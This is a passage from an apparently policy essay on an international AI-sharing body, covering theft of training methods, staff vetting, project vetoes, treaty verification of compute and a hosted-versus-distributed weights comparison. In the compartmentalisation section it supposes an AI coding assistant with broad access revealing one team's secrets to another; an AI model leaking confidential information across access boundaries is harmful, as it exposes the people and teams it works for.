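Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists how attackers might obtain a laboratory's training methods. They identified 44 ways, and the specialists worried most about those that involve people. An employee can accidentally give away a valuable idea at a party or a conference, and some ideas take only a few sentences to explain. The specialists also thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees. These are opinions, not counts of real thefts,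 but they fit the cases of Urenco and Mythos, which both began with contractors.

Background checks reduce leakage, but less for an international body than for a company. Checks can reveal debts or secret contacts with a foreign state. They are less helpful when an employee has open and legitimate ties to a member government that may later ask for a favour. Many countries would also dislike having another country's security service carry out the checks, because it would then hold a file on their best scientists.

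The main alternative is to divide the work so that few people know the whole method. Urenco did this between countries after 1993. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider such separation the most important principle for protecting methods. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with the people who need it. Level 3 adds formal labels and copying controls for sensitive documents, and staff begin to notice the inconvenience. Levels 4 and 5 may require isolated, shielded rooms and limits on travel and communication, which would change how the whole organisation works. Even then, an AI coding assistant with access to everything might reveal one team's secrets to another.

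These rules hinder research. Scientists who want to make a model safer may need to understand several parts of its training at once, and good scientists can find jobs where they are free to discuss their work. When officials took closer control of exchanges between American and Russian nuclear laboratories, the cooperation faltered.

Staff who leave an international body will remember what they learned there, but the body could require them to wait a year before joining a national AI programme. The wait would help when a method goes out of date quickly. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, but others for years. The wait would also discourage applicants, since few specialists could take a year away from their field.

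### Who approves projects

Belfield would give an international AI agency the same dual role as the IAEA. The IAEA's patchy project reviews suggest that such an agency's safeguards staff should see every proposal in full before approval and be able to block it. This veto would reduce diversion, provided that the safeguards staff do not report to the managers who want the project to go ahead.

The draft treaty to halt superintelligence would require on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve training runs above a certain size in writing, so either country could veto a run. Because the two countries are rivals, neither is likely to overlook diversion by the other. But either could also block a harmless project to hold the other back, and other members would have no veto.

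Even good reviewers may block more harmless projects than dangerous ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are dangerous, and that reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stop 5% of the rest. They will block 16 dangerous projects and 49 harmless ones, and four dangerous projects will go ahead. Members whose harmless projects are blocked will complain that the body is withholding what it promised. An independent appeals panel could approve some of these projects, but it would also have to see the details, so more people could leak them.

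### How members check compliance

Inspection can reduce demand by reassuring members about their rivals, but governments resist it partly because it can expose their secrets. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about companies' confidential information. But weak checks can miss violations. The Soviet Union broke the same ban in secret until defectors exposed its programme.

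Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "risks leaking sensitive information due to verification", but accept this because they believe a race to superintelligence would be far worse. As precautions, their draft would let inspectors look at data only under supervision, have the system log what they saw, and bar them from taking away data or storage devices. Military and intelligence sites could have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks.

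The same draft would require developers to show the technical body all their code and data for any training run above the reporting threshold, and to hand over copies of the model on request. The technical body would share information about these runs with the United States and China. It would therefore collect some of the material that a sharing body should be most reluctant to spread. The treaty's ban on frontier training reduces this danger, because the models in question would be well behind the frontier. Applying the same rules to frontier models would be much riskier.

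Other methods confirm a claim while revealing less:

- Instruments outside the computers can measure their power use, heat and network traffic. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also require slow cables that make large-scale training impractical.
- An inspector can send a puzzle to randomly chosen chips, in a proposal that Belfield describes. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work. The inspector learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work itself.
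- Inspectors can repeat a sample of the work that a developer has declared and see whether the results match. This would expose less if the computers involved stayed on the developer's site and reported only a match or a mismatch.
- Future chips could report on their own use or switch off if nobody can confirm compliance.

These methods are not yet ready to replace inspectors. Scher and colleagues say the research is at an early stage, and think current hardware probably has weaknesses that would let a chip's owner evade remote monitoring. Until the technology improves, they would either keep inspectors on site or turn the chips off. They cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that a capable state could not safely defeat. In November 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate, and thought the work would still take the full two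 to five years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* describes methods based on computing power as among the most promising, but also describes technical and practical obstacles. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives an example of how a cheat might evade each of the ten methods it examines.

The methods are also better suited to a ban on training than to a sharing arrangement. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to detect the creation of a new model than the dangerous use of an existing one. A body that shares models mainly has to worry about how they are used. If it hosts the model, it can read the logs, but these contain members' questions, which may reveal their plans or the weaknesses in their power grids. Members would therefore want to limit who could read the logs, which would make misuse somewhat harder to detect.

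### One body in two versions

Suppose a body with 30 member states obtains a new frontier model every year. In the first version, it sends the weights to every member and teaches ten engineers a year from each country how to train and adapt models. In the second, the weights stay at one site in one member's territory, and the other members use the model through logged accounts with usage limits. One of those other members leaves after three years.

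| What the departing member has | Weights and training | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The weights of three models, the newest less than a year old | None, except perhaps a distilled copy |
| People | 30 engineers who can train and adapt models | Staff who know how to use and test a model |
| Safeguards | It can remove them | They apply until the body closes its accounts, but not to a distilled copy |
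| Later progress | Its engineers can improve new open models | It has to catch up mostly by itself |
| What the body knows about its use | Very little | What it asked, and when |

The weights may matter least in the long run. If open models catch up within a year, the country will soon be able to download most of what the three models offer, but the engineers will remain useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months. If this continued and the engineers learned all the new methods, after three years they could match a given model with about one twenty-third of the computing power. Most of these methods would probably have become public anyway. If the body put the engineers only a year ahead of public knowledge, it would cut the computing power they needed by a factor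 of about 2.8.

The versions also differ in how easily outsiders could steal a model. Suppose each site holding the weights has a 1% chance of having them stolen in any year, independently of the others. Over three years, the chance of at least one theft is 3% with one site and 60% with 30. Members with poor security would raise the second figure. In the hosted version, thieves would be more likely to steal an account than the weights, and the body could close a stolen account.

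If the first version collapsed, all 30 countries would keep a powerful model and people who could improve it. If the second collapsed, the host might keep the model, and the others would have whatever they had copied or built.

### Would tight control defeat the purpose?

Critics of restriction would object that the hosted version gives members too little. Governments want to build their own industries and avoid depending on a foreign power, and an account that someone else can close doesn't help them do either. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the current emphasis on keeping AI from bad actors concentrates power in a few companies and distracts from strengthening computer systems against attack. It also argues that the restrictions are excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. European politicians called for sovereign AI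 after the American order of June 2026, which suggests that access that can be withdrawn can also make national programmes more attractive.

In the 30-state example, suppose that without the body, six of the 29 non-host countries would try to build a similar model and 40% of them would succeed, giving 2.4 new holders on average. Suppose also that what countries learn from hosted access raises the success rate to 45%. If one of the six decides that access is good enough and doesn't try, the average falls to 2.25. If all six still try and resentment leads two more to try as well, it rises to 3.6. The reactions of three governments could therefore determine whether the body slightly reduces the number of new holders or increases it by half.

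Distributing the weights would not solve this problem. Even if hosted access led all 29 countries to start their own programmes, about 13 would succeed, whereas distributing the weights would give every member the model at the start. Hosted access compares less well if national programmes take fewer precautions than the body would, or if failed attempts still leave countries close to success.

An international body could provide much of what members want without giving them a model to hold. It could repair software for hospitals and power grids in poorer countries, much as Project Glasswing's partners did for widely used programs, and help those countries adapt open models to local needs. This would address the complaint about weak defences better than the complaint about industry, because a country that receives finished repairs does not learn to make them.

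The body could also make access more dependable without making it deeper. It could promise notice before cutting off access for any reason other than misuse, sign contracts with developers in more than one country, and agree in advance with the host government on the grounds for an emergency order. These measures address the weakness that the June order exposed, though a later host government might not keep its predecessor's promise.

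A body could also share more as the danger falls. When Google decides whether it can release a model, it considers whether similar models with few safeguards are already public, since its own release would then add little risk. A body could use this test to release the weights of older models once open models have caught up with them. Members would gain weights they could keep, and the leading countries would stay ahead, much as in Stafford and Trager's pact. The test suits weights better than training methods, because a method that improved last year's model may also improve next year's.

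None of this would satisfy a government that regards the host as an enemy. China is unlikely to rely on a model hosted in Virginia for its defence, and the United States would not rely on one in Shanghai. For these governments, agreed limits and checks on each other's programmes are more likely to reduce demand than access to a model hosted by a rival.
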